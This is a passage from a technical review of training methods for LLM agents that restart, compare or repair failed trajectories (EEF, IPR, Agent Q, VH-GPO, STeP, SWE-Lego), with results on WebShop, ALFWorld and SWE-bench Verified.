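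*MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for robots, where a sound decision can fail because the gripper slips. A language model proposes a correction to a failed run. The simulator returns to the state before the suspected mistake and runs the alternatives from there, with the same physical disturbances in each branch. An action's score is the share of its continuations that complete the current stage of the task. Training uses only the highest-scoring action at each state, and only if at least one of its continuations succeeded.

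In simulation, the resulting 4-billion-parameter policy recovered from 26.3% of injected failures, compared with 16.7% for the best alternative. Its overall success rate was 16.8%, compared with 15.8% for the closest competitor, a difference within the variation between runs. The method also proposes new actions, so the better recovery can't be attributed to the stricter test alone.

### What hundreds of restarts can find

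Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how a coding agent's chance of success changes over a failed run. They define the prefix value

$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t, \pi, \text{remaining steps})$$

as the chance that the same agent succeeds if it continues from history $h_t$. The loss at step $t$ is $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. On a failed run these losses add up to the agent's initial chance of success, so each step has a share of the blame and a step that helps has a negative share.

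Shen and colleagues studied 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. They began with eight continuations from states about five steps apart, then added more around the largest drops, using an average of 331 continuations per run. At that rate, covering GPT-4's 7,232 failed WebShop trajectories would take about 2.4 million continuations. A single pass of EEF with five restarts per trajectory would take about 36,000.

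Even so, the method couldn't reliably find a single decisive step. When Shen and colleagues simulated the procedure on curves they had already measured, it identified the exact step with the largest drop in 28% of trials and came within three steps in 47%. With 32 continuations from a state, the estimated chance of success still has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

Another difficulty was that most of the failures were gradual. In 30 of the 47 runs, the agent's probability of success fell over several steps, and in only 17 did a single step account for at least half of the total drop. EEF's rule works best on sudden drops, and in a gradual decline, the segment it identifies as harmful is largely random.

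When the success rate clearly dropped, it tended to do so early and at a step that seemed harmless. The largest drop came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and 81% of the steps where it occurred only read something. In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong class. The success rate fell from 9 of 32 continuations started just before that step to 0 of 32 started just after it.

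Language models asked to name the first mistake rarely picked these steps. Only 7 of 188 answers from four such judges named the step with the largest drop, though that figure is partly unfair to the judges because the measurement often misses the exact step too. Shen and colleagues also tested 95 of the steps the judges had named and found no drop in 64. This is stronger evidence against the judges, although 16 continuations on each side of a step can miss a small drop.

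Despite the uncertainty, the measured values helped Shen and colleagues choose when to abandon a run and start again from the beginning. They estimated that this would raise expected success on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, while starting again at the step a judge had named would lower it slightly. In 240 actual fresh starts, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued. A trainer may therefore need only a state from which the agent is clearly more or less likely to succeed, rather than the exact faulty step.

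### Helpful to this policy

A restart measures what the policy can do from a state, not whether the expert's action was right. Suppose GPT-4 correctly clicks on a teapot that comes in several sizes, but the policy fails from that page because it doesn't know how to select a size. If the policy had succeeded from the previous state by buying something simpler, EEF would mark GPT-4's correct click as harmful.

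*SCAN* (2025) describes the same problem in maths, where automatic labelling marks a step as correct if at least one sampled continuation reaches the right answer. The labels are often wrong, mainly because the model that writes the continuations is limited. A grader trained on them learns how likely that model is to solve the problem.

This dependence is partly an advantage for training, because an expert action that leads to a state the policy can't handle may be correct but not yet worth learning. EEF also repeats its restarts after each round of training, so an action that looked harmful at first can look helpful once the policy has learned what to do next. But old judgements may be wrong if they are reused without new restarts or applied to a different policy.

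The number of steps left also affects the measurement. When Shen and colleagues repeated it with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, they gave the agent the full step limit after each restart in ten trajectories. In all ten, the largest drop moved to a later step, so some of the apparent harm had come from the agent running out of steps.

### Imitating the expert's actions or only starting after them

Reinforcement learning can also use restarts, but the trainer has to decide whether to train on the replayed actions. EEF trains on the useful ones. Another option is to use the replayed actions only to reach the restart state, and train on what the policy does next.

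Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, compared the two with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Their teacher trajectories were successful, unlike the failures EEF uses, and their method, Prefix-GRPO, starts the student from several points along each. One version applies GRPO only to the student's continuation, and the full version also raises the probability of the teacher's earlier actions. These are average success rates:

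| Environment | GRPO from the beginning | Restarts, continuation only | Restarts, teacher's actions too |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, crafting recipes | 64.9 | 66.3 | 81.6 |
| BabyAI, a grid world | 93.5 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| ALFWorld | 63.6 | 52.6 | 70.3 |

Starting partway through gave almost no benefit by itself, and in ALFWorld it made results worse. A student that always starts on the second page of search results can learn to buy the right teapot without learning to get to that page. *PIVOT* (2026) found a similar pattern in reasoning problems. A student that only continued a teacher's solution made little progress, and also training it on the teacher's part improved its rewards. Both results support EEF's decision to imitate the helpful expert actions.

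However, SFT on whole teacher trajectories followed by reinforcement learning averaged higher than Prefix-GRPO in all three environments, reaching 88.1% in TextCraft and 76.5% in ALFWorld. Restarts are therefore most useful when the expert has failed, because a trainer can imitate the whole trajectory when the expert succeeds.

The experiments also bear on where EEF restarts and which teacher actions it trains on. Restarting at 25%, 50% and 70% of the way through a TextCraft trajectory gave 80.0%, close to the 81.6% from restarting where the model's uncertainty changed sharply. Restarting earlier, at 10%, 30% and 50%, gave 75.8%. Evenly spaced restarts therefore look like a reasonable default. Training on the teacher's actions only when the continuation succeeded, which resembles EEF's rule, gave 76.5%, compared with 70.8% when their weight was constant. Weighting them by the size of the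 continuation's advantage did better, but that rule also raises the probability of teacher actions that precede a failed continuation, which would be risky if the teacher had failed. Most of these results come from single training runs.

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice and masks every replayed action. Its method, Prefix Sampling, restarts a coding agent from its own earlier attempts. On tasks the agent mostly fails, it starts partway through one of its successes, and on tasks it mostly solves, it starts partway through one of its failures. This aims for a success rate near 50%, where GRPO gets the most contrast between rollouts. The replayed actions came from the agent itself, so they contain no expert skill to copy, and without the mask they would receive credit or blame for the outcome of the new continuation.

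On SWE-bench Verified, Prefix Sampling brought Qwen3-14B to the baseline's best score in half the time and reached a best score of 29.5%, compared with the baseline's 27.4%. In a maths experiment, using only the head starts made training 1.13 times as fast, while using both kinds of restart made it 1.92 times as fast, so the failed beginnings clearly contributed. An expert's failed trajectory can still help with a task that the agent always fails, but Prefix Sampling can't, because it needs at least one success in eight attempts to supply a head start.

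*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) also restarts from failures, on problems that a model nearly always solves. The model became better at recovering from misleading early steps, but it may have become slightly less likely to follow correct ones. Too many recovery examples could also make a model trained with EEF less likely to follow correct steps, especially since some of EEF's "recoveries" follow a harmless segment.

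### Choosing fewer places to restart

Some later systems use other information to choose one state to restart from, instead of testing many. In *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026), an agent answers questions by searching for evidence, and a program can measure how much of the required evidence it has found. If no attempt in a group earns the full reward, the trainer takes the attempt with the most evidence, cuts it after the last search that added any, and lets the agent continue from there. A better continuation replaces the worst attempt in the group. This method needs only one restart, but it requires a reward that tracks progress, which WebShop doesn't provide before the purchase.

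*CUA-Master* (2026) uses restarts to collect training data for agents that operate a computer. When an attempt fails, the system estimates the earliest step where the agent went wrong, returns the virtual machine to that point and lets the agent continue with feedback about the error. It keeps only the most efficient successful branch. A wrong estimate mostly wastes a retry, because failed branches don't enter the training set. Unlike EEF, the system doesn't keep the agent's mistake in the history, so the data contain fewer examples of recovery.

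### Putting the environment back

All of these methods need an environment that can return to an earlier state. That is fairly easy in WebShop or ScienceWorld, where the trainer can start a new copy and repeat the expert's actions, but in software tasks the same commands can produce different results. Shen and colleagues replayed each run in a fresh container, compared every reply and changed file with the original record, and rejected the run at the first mismatch. They ignored harmless differences such as timestamps and temporary file names, but could still reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs.

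Using only replayable trajectories also changes the training set, because it excludes tasks with random or time-dependent behaviour. An unnoticed mismatch is worse, because the policy starts with a history that doesn't fit the state of the environment, and any failure may be unrelated to the expert's last action.

Repeating an expert's actions on a live service may be impossible or harmful. An expert that placed an order or sent an email can't undo it, and replaying its trajectory five times would place five more orders or send five more emails. EEF could learn from such a trajectory only if the trainer had a simulated copy of the service.

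## Comparing a good and a bad action at the same point

Step-level preference learning aims to penalise only the mistake, whereas EEF never penalises mistakes and ETO penalises them along with most of the sound actions. It holds the history fixed, takes two possible next actions, estimates which one leads to success more often, and trains the agent to prefer it. Earlier actions stay in the history and are not penalised. The estimate is hard to get right. In the ETO experiments, step-level training with a crude estimate produced an agent that performed worse than an untrained model.

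### One decision at a time

For a history $h$, a better action $a^+$ and a worse action $a^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid h)} \right)$$

The trajectory-level loss has the same form but adds up these log-ratios over every action of both attempts.

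The failed teapot attempt could supply three such pairs:

| Where the agent is | Better action | Worse action |
|---|---|---|
| Second page of results | Buy the right teapot | Click on the small teapot (action 3) |
| The small teapot's page | Go back to the search (action 4) | Buy the small teapot |
| List of results, reopened | Buy the right teapot | Buy the 55-dollar teapot (action 5) |

The two mistakes get a negative weight and the recovery a positive one. The search and the move to the next page get none.

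A shared history also changes where the lost probability goes. In the earlier softmax example, penalising the small teapot alone raised the agent's chance of choosing the overpriced one from 60% to 81%. In a pair, the normalising terms of the two updates cancel:

$$\Delta z_{a^+} = +\eta, \qquad \Delta z_{a^-} = -\eta, \qquad \Delta z_v = 0 \ \text{ for every other option } v$$

With $\eta = 1$ again, the chance of choosing the expensive teapot goes from 60 to 61%, the small one from 30 to 11%, and the right one from 10 to 28%. Nearly all of the probability that the small teapot loses goes to the right one.

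This protection is weaker in a real network. In OLMo-1B, the preferred answer, "No", became unlikely even though it followed the same prompt as the rejected answer.

### Why ETO's step-wise version failed

To build their step-wise pairs in WebShop, Song and colleagues replayed the first few actions of an expert trajectory, then let the agent choose the next action and continue to the end. The "good" action in each pair came from the attempt with the higher final reward.

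| Training | Learning rate | $\beta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | – | 63.1 |
| Step pairs | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 8.3 |
| Step pairs | $10^{-7}$ | 0.5 | 62.8 |
| Step and trajectory pairs | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 64.3 |
| Trajectory pairs | $10^{-6}$ | 0.1 | 67.4 |

Song and colleagues suspect that their estimates of action quality were inaccurate, because they judged each action only by the final reward. A single attempt is a small sample, and the comparison was also biased because the expert finished the attempt containing the expert's action, while the weaker agent finished the other. If the agent typed a search as good as the expert's but misclicked later, the search was still penalized. This probably happened often, since the agent made a perfect purchase in only a third of test tasks after SFT.

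Bad labels may not be the only cause of the collapse. The reward fell from the untuned model's 17.9 to 8.3, so training destroyed basic skills. Penalizing actions that closely resemble good ones can cause this, as it did in the agent that stopped closing its tool calls. A lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$ limited the damage, but the agent still finished slightly below its starting point, which suggests that the pairs contained little useful signal.

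### Finishing the task several times from each action

Iterative step-level process refinement (IPR), which Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) describe in *Watch Every Step!*, uses better estimates. The same agent, frozen after SFT, finishes the task from both actions, and it does so $N = 5$ times from each. The value of an action is the average final reward:

$$r_s(h_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(u, e^{(i)}\big)$$

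As in Song and colleagues' version, the agent explores from points along an expert trajectory. The agent's action counts as a mistake only if its value is lower than the expert action's by more than a margin $\tau$ and the agent's attempt also ends with a lower reward.

IPR's step loss, however, compares everything from the disputed action onward, not just that action, so it still penalizes sound actions that follow the mistake. Training also includes ETO's trajectory-level loss and ordinary imitation of the better attempt.

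These are average rewards for Llama-2-7B, including a set of database-query tasks called InterCodeSQL:

| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

IPR also beat ETO with three other base models in WebShop and InterCodeSQL, by 2.3 to 5.8 points. Without the step loss, IPR's WebShop reward fell to 66.4, about ETO's level. The step values helped PPO even more, raising its score in familiar ALFWorld rooms from 22.1 with final rewards to 65.7.

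Five continuations still give a noisy estimate of how good an action is. Suppose two actions are equally good, each leading to success half the time, and rewards are pass or fail. The expert's action will then appear better by more than 0.5 about 5% of the time, and by more than 0.01 about 38% of the time. Xiong, Song and colleagues used the 0.5 margin in ALFWorld and the 0.01 margin in WebShop. WebShop's graded rewards change the exact figure, but a margin of 0.01 can't filter out much noise. When they checked WebShop pairs against a rule that scores each page by the products it offers, up to 82% were in the right order. That check used a margin of 0.35, so the pairs used in training were probably less accurate.

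Three rounds of IPR on WebShop took 5.3 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 2.5 for ETO and 1 for SFT. The reward was then 68.2, less than a point above ETO's. A fourth round raised it to 71.3, and a fifth lowered it to 68.1.

A trained reward model can replace the sampling. One trained on 70,000 scored actions kept about a third of IPR's gain over ETO for Llama-2-7B and three-quarters for Llama 3 8B. The reward model's training data included no actions from Llama 3 8B.

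### Searching a tree of actions

IPR compares one agent action with one expert action, while Monte Carlo tree search needs no expert because it compares several of the agent's own actions. At each point the agent proposes a few actions, follows one that looks promising or that it has rarely tried, and continues to the end of the task. The search uses the result to update the average reward of every action along the path. After many passes, the trainer can compare the average rewards of actions that branch from the same point.

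Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) trained a web agent this way in *Agent Q*. Because successes are rare on long tasks, they mix the search average with a ranking in which the base model orders its own proposals:

$$Q(h,a) = \alpha\, Q_{\text{search}}(h,a) + (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{rank}}(h,a)$$

Two actions form a pair if their values differ by more than a threshold. If the preferences follow the true action values, the policy that minimises the step loss is

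$$\pi^*(a \mid h) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(h,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

which is also the best policy for the reinforcement learning objective. The guarantee is only as good as the estimates of $Q$.

In WebShop, step pairs improved on trajectory-level DPO by 0.9 points. On OpenTable, a live restaurant-booking site, the difference was 9.9 points. Llama 3 70B started at 18.6% and reached 67.2% after imitating 600 successful bookings. Trajectory-level DPO then brought it to 71.8%, and Agent Q to 81.7%.

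Putta and colleagues attribute the contrast to task length. OpenTable tasks take 13.9 steps on average and their WebShop tasks 6.8, and on short tasks a model can learn from outcomes alone which actions mattered. This fits the argument that uniform blame averages out, and suggests how long tasks can get before it starts to hurt training. But only Agent Q used the model's rankings, so they may account for part of the gain.

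Collecting data with the search took a day. Like restarting, the search needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. Putta and colleagues warn that an agent exploring the web unsupervised can make costly errors, for example with bank transfers.

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, put the pairs to a different use. They leave the agent unchanged and train a separate model of 1.3 billion parameters to score actions. At test time, the agent proposes five actions at each step and carries out the one with the highest score:

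$$Q(h,a) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)$$

A penalty in this setup can't damage the agent's ability to write actions. With Phi-3-mini as the agent, the average reward in WebShop rose from 0.30 to 0.61, compared with 0.53 for ETO. The scorer, trained only on data from Phi-3-mini, also raised GPT-4o-mini's average reward from 0.49 to 0.64.

The study compares the two kinds of pair fairly directly. With five proposals, a scorer trained on whole trajectories reached 0.50, while one trained on single steps reached 0.61. The step-level scorer also led with three and seven proposals. The test set has only 100 tasks, but a consistent lead of 8 to 12 points is still credible evidence that training on single steps works better.

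Zhai and colleagues also compared the scores of actions from successful and failed attempts. The distributions overlapped, which they attribute partly to good actions in failed attempts. The method needs up to 30 search passes per training task, and the agent has to write several candidate actions at every step whenever it is used.

### Assuming the expert is right

The easiest way to label a pair is to assume that the expert's action is better, which doesn't require running the environment. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agentic Critical Training*. At each step of a successful expert trajectory, they sample one action from the untrained model and discard it if it matches the expert's. They then show the model both actions in random order and ask it to reason about which is better. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for choosing the expert's action, whatever its reasoning.

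At first, Qwen3-8B chose the expert's action in only 45% of held-out ALFWorld pairs, slightly worse than guessing. After the training it chose correctly in 86.5%. This stage comes before ordinary imitation, with further reinforcement learning as an option. The figures are success rates, except for ScienceWorld, where they are scores out of 100:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
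|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 62.1 | 59.5 | 21.5 | 30.0 |
| Imitation only | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Judging, then imitation | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then RL | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the pairs, imitation, RL | 93.6 | 90.1 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
| Judging, imitation, RL | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Learning to judge beat DPO on the same pairs by 1 to 3 points in all four tests. Extra training alone doesn't explain the gain, because a second round of reinforcement learning in place of the judging stage lowered every score. Labelling takes few resources, but training takes a lot of compute because the model writes eight answers to each pair on each of three passes. The experiments used 16 GPUs.

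The assumption fails when the sampled action is just as good as the expert's. A search for "blue teapot ceramic 1 litre" would be wrongly counted as a mistake because its wording differs from the expert's. *Agentic-DPO* reduces the problem by dropping candidates that call the same tool as the expert with the same arguments, ignoring differences in formatting. It also scales the loss by length so that long actions don't dominate. Neither step handles cases where two different searches would both have worked.

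All of these pairs also lie along a good trajectory, so the model never practises choosing after a mistake. *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the agent's own failures instead. An expert proposes alternatives at each step, and a scoring model selects steps where the agent's action looks poor and an alternative looks good. The agent then continues from the alternative, and the pair enters the training set only if the agent succeeds. This checks that the alternative can work, but the evidence against the original action is weaker, since the agent may have failed because of a later action.

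If a program can check individual actions, two ordinary attempts may be enough to compare a good action with a bad one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends grouping steps by the state of the web page, then pairing an action that passed the check with an action from another attempt that failed it. The failed action might be setting a priority to "Low" when the goal was "High". This requires no restarts, but two attempts have to reach the same page state.

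### A teacher that hands control back

On the hardest tasks, the agent may have no good action of its own to compare. When all eight rollouts in a GRPO group fail, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) bring in a teacher in *VH-GPO*, and return control to the student as soon as it can finish by itself:

1. The trainer picks the failed attempt with the latest state that still leaves enough steps for a recovery, and restores that state.
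2. The teacher gets two tries at finishing the task from there. If both fail, the trainer goes back to earlier states, ending with the start of the task.
3. Once the teacher succeeds, the trainer looks for the earliest state along the recovery from which the student can finish. The student gets two tries at each state tested, then four fresh ones at the chosen state, and at least one of the four must succeed.
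4. The trainer replays the combined attempt from the beginning and uses it only if it succeeds again.

The combined attempt consists of the student's opening, the teacher's bridge and the student's ending. The student imitates the bridge and its own ending, and the opening has no weight in training. The student also learns from one pair of actions, taken at the first point where the teacher's choice differed from the student's in the failed attempt.

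A student might always search correctly and then buy an overpriced teapot from the first page. The teacher takes over after the search, moves to the next page and buys the right teapot. If the student can make that purchase itself, the bridge is just the move to the next page. The pair ranks that move above buying from the first page, and the search is not blamed for any of the eight failures.

These are success rates for Qwen2.5 models of two sizes:

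| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.4 | 71.6 | 78.1 | 71.6 |
| VH-GPO | 94.8 | 77.3 | 95.6 | 79.7 |

The teacher was a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, so the larger, 7B student learned from a model smaller than itself. Recovery and testing added only 1.8% to the 7B student's output tokens in ALFWorld and 2.6% in WebShop, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. VH-GPO's lead over other recent methods is much smaller than its lead over GRPO. One of those methods, which gives each action in a rollout its own credit, came within about 2 points of VH-GPO on every test.

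The 7B gains came from very few examples. In ALFWorld, the trainer selected 50 failed groups, the teacher recovered 25, and 18 produced a usable combined attempt. In WebShop, 150 failed groups produced 10 usable combined attempts. A few examples could have a large effect if they turn tasks the student always fails into tasks it sometimes solves, because GRPO can then learn from those tasks. Still, ten examples seem few for an 8-point gain in WebShop, where scores varied by 3 to 5 points between runs.

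Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using the 1.5B student in ALFWorld:

| Version | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.8 | – |
| No imitation of the student's ending | 90.6 | −4.2 |
| No comparison of actions | 88.3 | −6.5 |
| Teacher finishes the task, student imitates all of it | 87.0 | −7.8 |
| No imitation of the teacher's bridge | 80.5 | −14.3 |
| GRPO with four extra attempts per selected group | 64.3 | −30.5 |

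Giving the student more attempts on its own closed little of the gap. Letting the teacher finish also did worse than handing control back to the student, even though it gave the student more expert actions to copy. VH-GPO's search is limited, so it may miss an earlier point where the student could have taken over.

### Showing the right action or marking the wrong one

Imitating the teacher's bridge helped more than twice as much as comparing actions. This makes sense for groups in which every attempt failed, since a penalty alone doesn't supply a good action.

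The two figures don't isolate the value of a penalty, however. Half of the comparison loss raises the probability of the teacher's action, so some of the 6.5 points come from showing the right action. The comparison may also have been worth more per action, since it covers one decision per recovery, while the bridge averaged about nine actions in the 7B ALFWorld run.

IPR gives similar evidence. Removing its imitation loss lowered scores by 9.5 points in WebShop, about 10 in new ALFWorld rooms and nearly 30 in InterCodeSQL. Removing the step comparison lowered them by 3 to 5 points. Without imitation, the InterCodeSQL agent scored 31.7, down from 54.9 after SFT, so training on the comparisons alone made the agent much worse. Xiong, Song and colleagues point out that DPO controls only the gap between good and bad actions, which is risky when far fewer actions are right than wrong.

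Agentic Critical Training is a partial exception. Judging alone was much worse than imitation in ALFWorld, but better in ScienceWorld (30.0 against 21.9). Liu and colleagues also came closest to testing the penalty itself. They used the same pairs either for SFT on the correct choice, which has no penalty, or for DPO, which does, and followed both with imitation and reinforcement learning. DPO scored 3.7 points higher in WebShop and 3.5 higher in ScienceWorld, but 1.2 and 2.7 lower in the two ALFWorld tests. Both versions were later trained on the right actions through imitation, so a penalty may be most useful as an addition to imitation, and even then only in some environments.

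## Repairing failed trajectories: masking errors, inserting corrections, changing the goal, trying again

If showing an agent the right action helps more than penalising the wrong one, it may be better to repair a failed trajectory and train the agent to imitate the repaired version. Trainers do this in four ways, and each has beaten training on successes alone, by about 1 to 11 percentage points.

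| Repair | What the trainer starts with | What changes | What the agent imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask the errors | A finished attempt | Faulty actions get zero weight | All the other actions |
| Insert a correction | An attempt up to its error | A better action follows or replaces the faulty one | The sound actions and the correction |
| Change the goal | A failed attempt | The instruction | Every action, under the new instruction |
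| Try again with advice | Several failures on one task | A teacher makes a fresh attempt | The new, successful attempt |

### Masking errors that the software reports

A masked action stays in the history, so the agent can learn to recover from an error without learning to make it. The simplest way to find errors is to look for error messages. In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected attempts at software issues from a 480-billion-parameter teacher. They used text patterns to find error messages and masked the action that caused each one, such as a tool call with invalid arguments. They made an exception for errors from reproducing a bug or running tests, presumably because an agent has good reason to trigger a bug before fixing it.

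They also tried a curriculum that starts with short trajectories and adds longer ones later. These are the percentages of SWE-bench Verified issues that the trained models resolved:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 39.4 | 48.8 |
| Curriculum | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Error mask | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| Both | 42.2 | 52.6 |

The mask added 2 to 3 points, with or without the curriculum. But most of the masked errors were probably in successful trajectories, since 14,100 of the 18,100 training runs had solved their issue.

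In the other 4,000 runs, the agent found the code that needed fixing but didn't fix it correctly. Adding these runs raised the smaller model's score from 41.0% to 42.2%. A wrong fix often produces no error message when the agent writes it, so the model probably learned to copy some failed fixes along with the good searches. The searches seem to have helped more than the failed fixes hurt, although some of the gain may have come from the training set being 28% larger.

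In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a similar mask for agents that analyse Earth-observation data by writing Python. They mask a turn if its code crashes or breaks a rule of the environment, and they too apply the mask inside successful trajectories. Fine-tuning on only 12 training tasks raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 176 new tasks from 31.8% to 41.5%. The mask's share of that gain is unknown, because the training data also came from a teacher that had received hints based on its earlier failures.

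### Masking inside failed trajectories

Many mistakes in failed runs don't trigger an error message, so finding them requires judging each step. Slinko and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to label every step in 5,000 failed software runs as good, harmful or unnecessary, without telling it that the runs had failed. They then masked only the harmful steps in training. The labels cost $660, or about 13 cents per run.

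The table shows how the resulting agents did on SWE-bench Verified. The last column gives the percentage of issues that an agent solved at least once in seven attempts.

| Training data | Resolved | Solved at least once in seven |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 successes | 30.9 | 45.8 |
| Successes and 5,000 failures, no mask | 28.5 | 43.8 |
| Successes and failures, failures masked | 32.2 | 45.8 |
| Successes and failures, both masked | 29.4 | 41.2 |
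| Failures only, no mask | 28.5 | 42.3 |
| Failures only, masked | 29.7 | 43.2 |

With the mask, training on the failures helped slightly instead of hurting. The agent solved issues more reliably than one trained on successes alone, though it didn't solve more of them over seven attempts.

The gain over successes alone is 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The evidence is still modest, because each of these two results appears to come from a single trained model, and models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The evidence from training on failures only is stronger, because Slinko and colleagues trained three models without the mask and two with it. In that comparison, the mask added about 1 point.

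Claude's labels were poor. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, it caught only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it called harmful were harmful. Slinko and colleagues checked steps from failed runs by hand and classified up to 24% of them as mistakes. If 24% of steps are mistakes and Claude misses 72% of those, about 17 in every 100 steps would be mistakes that stay in the loss. A better critic might therefore produce a larger gain, although some of the remaining mistakes may do little damage.

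Masking flagged steps in the successful runs as well lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, whereas Tao and colleagues gained from masking errors in successes. The difference may come from how each team found the errors. An error message is good evidence that something went wrong, but Claude compared each step with the shortest correct path it could find. By that standard, opening a file that turns out to be irrelevant can count as harmful, even if it helped the agent rule something out. Successful runs also contain fewer real mistakes, so false alarms probably make up a larger share of their flagged steps.

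### Inserting a correction during the attempt

Masking errors can teach an agent to recover only if it recovered during the attempt. If it didn't, a teacher can supply the missing step. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called STeP, in which the teacher intervenes while the attempt is still running.

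Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on half of their successful expert trajectories. The resulting agent then attempted the tasks from the other half while a larger model, Qwen1.5-110B, checked each action and its result. In one example, an agent shopping for a beige bath brush selects green. Qwen writes the next turn as if it were the agent, explaining the mistake and selecting beige. The agent then buys the right brush.

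The trainers kept the attempts that contained a correction and ended in success, leaving out those with many errors. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama-2-7B on the 708 remaining attempts and the original half of the expert data, masking the errors but not the corrections. These are average rewards out of 100:

| Training data | WebShop | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
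|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the expert data | 55.5 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 54.1 |
| All the expert data | 56.5 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 65.0 | 61.1 |
| Half, plus corrected attempts | 61.8 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 66.4 | 66.0 |
| Same, without the mask | 59.5 | 81.6 | 71.9 | 62.0 | 57.6 |

The 708 corrected attempts helped more than the other half of the expert data, which contained about 2,800 trajectories. This is plausible because an expert that makes few mistakes has little occasion to show how to recover from them.

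The mask itself helped in WebShop and ScienceWorld but lowered the score in familiar ALFWorld rooms by 10 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that because ALFWorld tolerates wrong actions, imitating some of them lets the agent explore more.

The quality of the corrections also depends on the teacher. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, both models improved in WebShop and ALFWorld, but their ScienceWorld scores fell by 9 and 3 points, respectively. The teacher, Qwen1.5-110B, scored only about 20 in ScienceWorld when it attempted the tasks itself, so it may have been too weak at those tasks to provide good corrections.

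Some mistakes can't be corrected this way, because the teacher reacts only after the action has taken effect. In the teapot example, the teacher could send the agent back from the small teapot, but the overpriced purchase would end the attempt before the teacher could respond.

### Letting the model correct itself

In *Agent-R* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agent finds its own mistakes. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a tree search first collects a varied set of good and bad attempts. The agent then reads a failed one and labels each action good, bad or uncertain. The revision starts at the first bad action, and the agent trains on the resulting recovery. When the cycle repeats, the improved agent revises a new batch of failures.

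This requires no stronger model, but an agent may not recognise a mistake that it didn't know to avoid. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) raises this problem for agents that critique themselves at test time, because their critiques are only as good as their understanding of the environment. The same limit probably applies when the critiques are used as training data.

A reference solution can make up for some of that missing knowledge. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InT* on difficult maths problems, using Qwen3-4B. The model compares its failed solution with a correct one, finds its first error and rewrites only that step. Checking work against an answer is easier than solving the problem, so a model can often do this for problems it has never solved.

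Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first error in each of a set of failed solutions, and more than 60% of these errors came after the 50th step, where a step is roughly a paragraph of reasoning. A uniform penalty on such a solution would punish at least 50 sound steps along with the mistake.

Yang and colleagues measured what a correction is worth on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each. They let it continue 32 times from several points:

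| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Those steps and the error | 29 | 0.07% |
| Those steps and the correction | 80 | 1.56% |
| Those steps and a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |

Removing the error barely helped, because it didn't show the model what to do instead. The model also did no better continuing from the steps before the error than starting over, so a step can be correct without bringing the model closer to a solution. Adding a correction raised the success rate about twentyfold, though most of that effect depended on the reference solution.

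For training, Yang and colleagues kept corrections that led to at least one success and discarded those that gave away the final answer. If the first error is at step $t^\star$ and the model replaces it with $\tilde y_{t^\star}$, the objective is

$$J_{\text{InT}}(\theta) = \sum_{j<t^\star} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid h_j) + \log \pi_\theta(\tilde y_{t^\star} \mid h_{t^\star})$$

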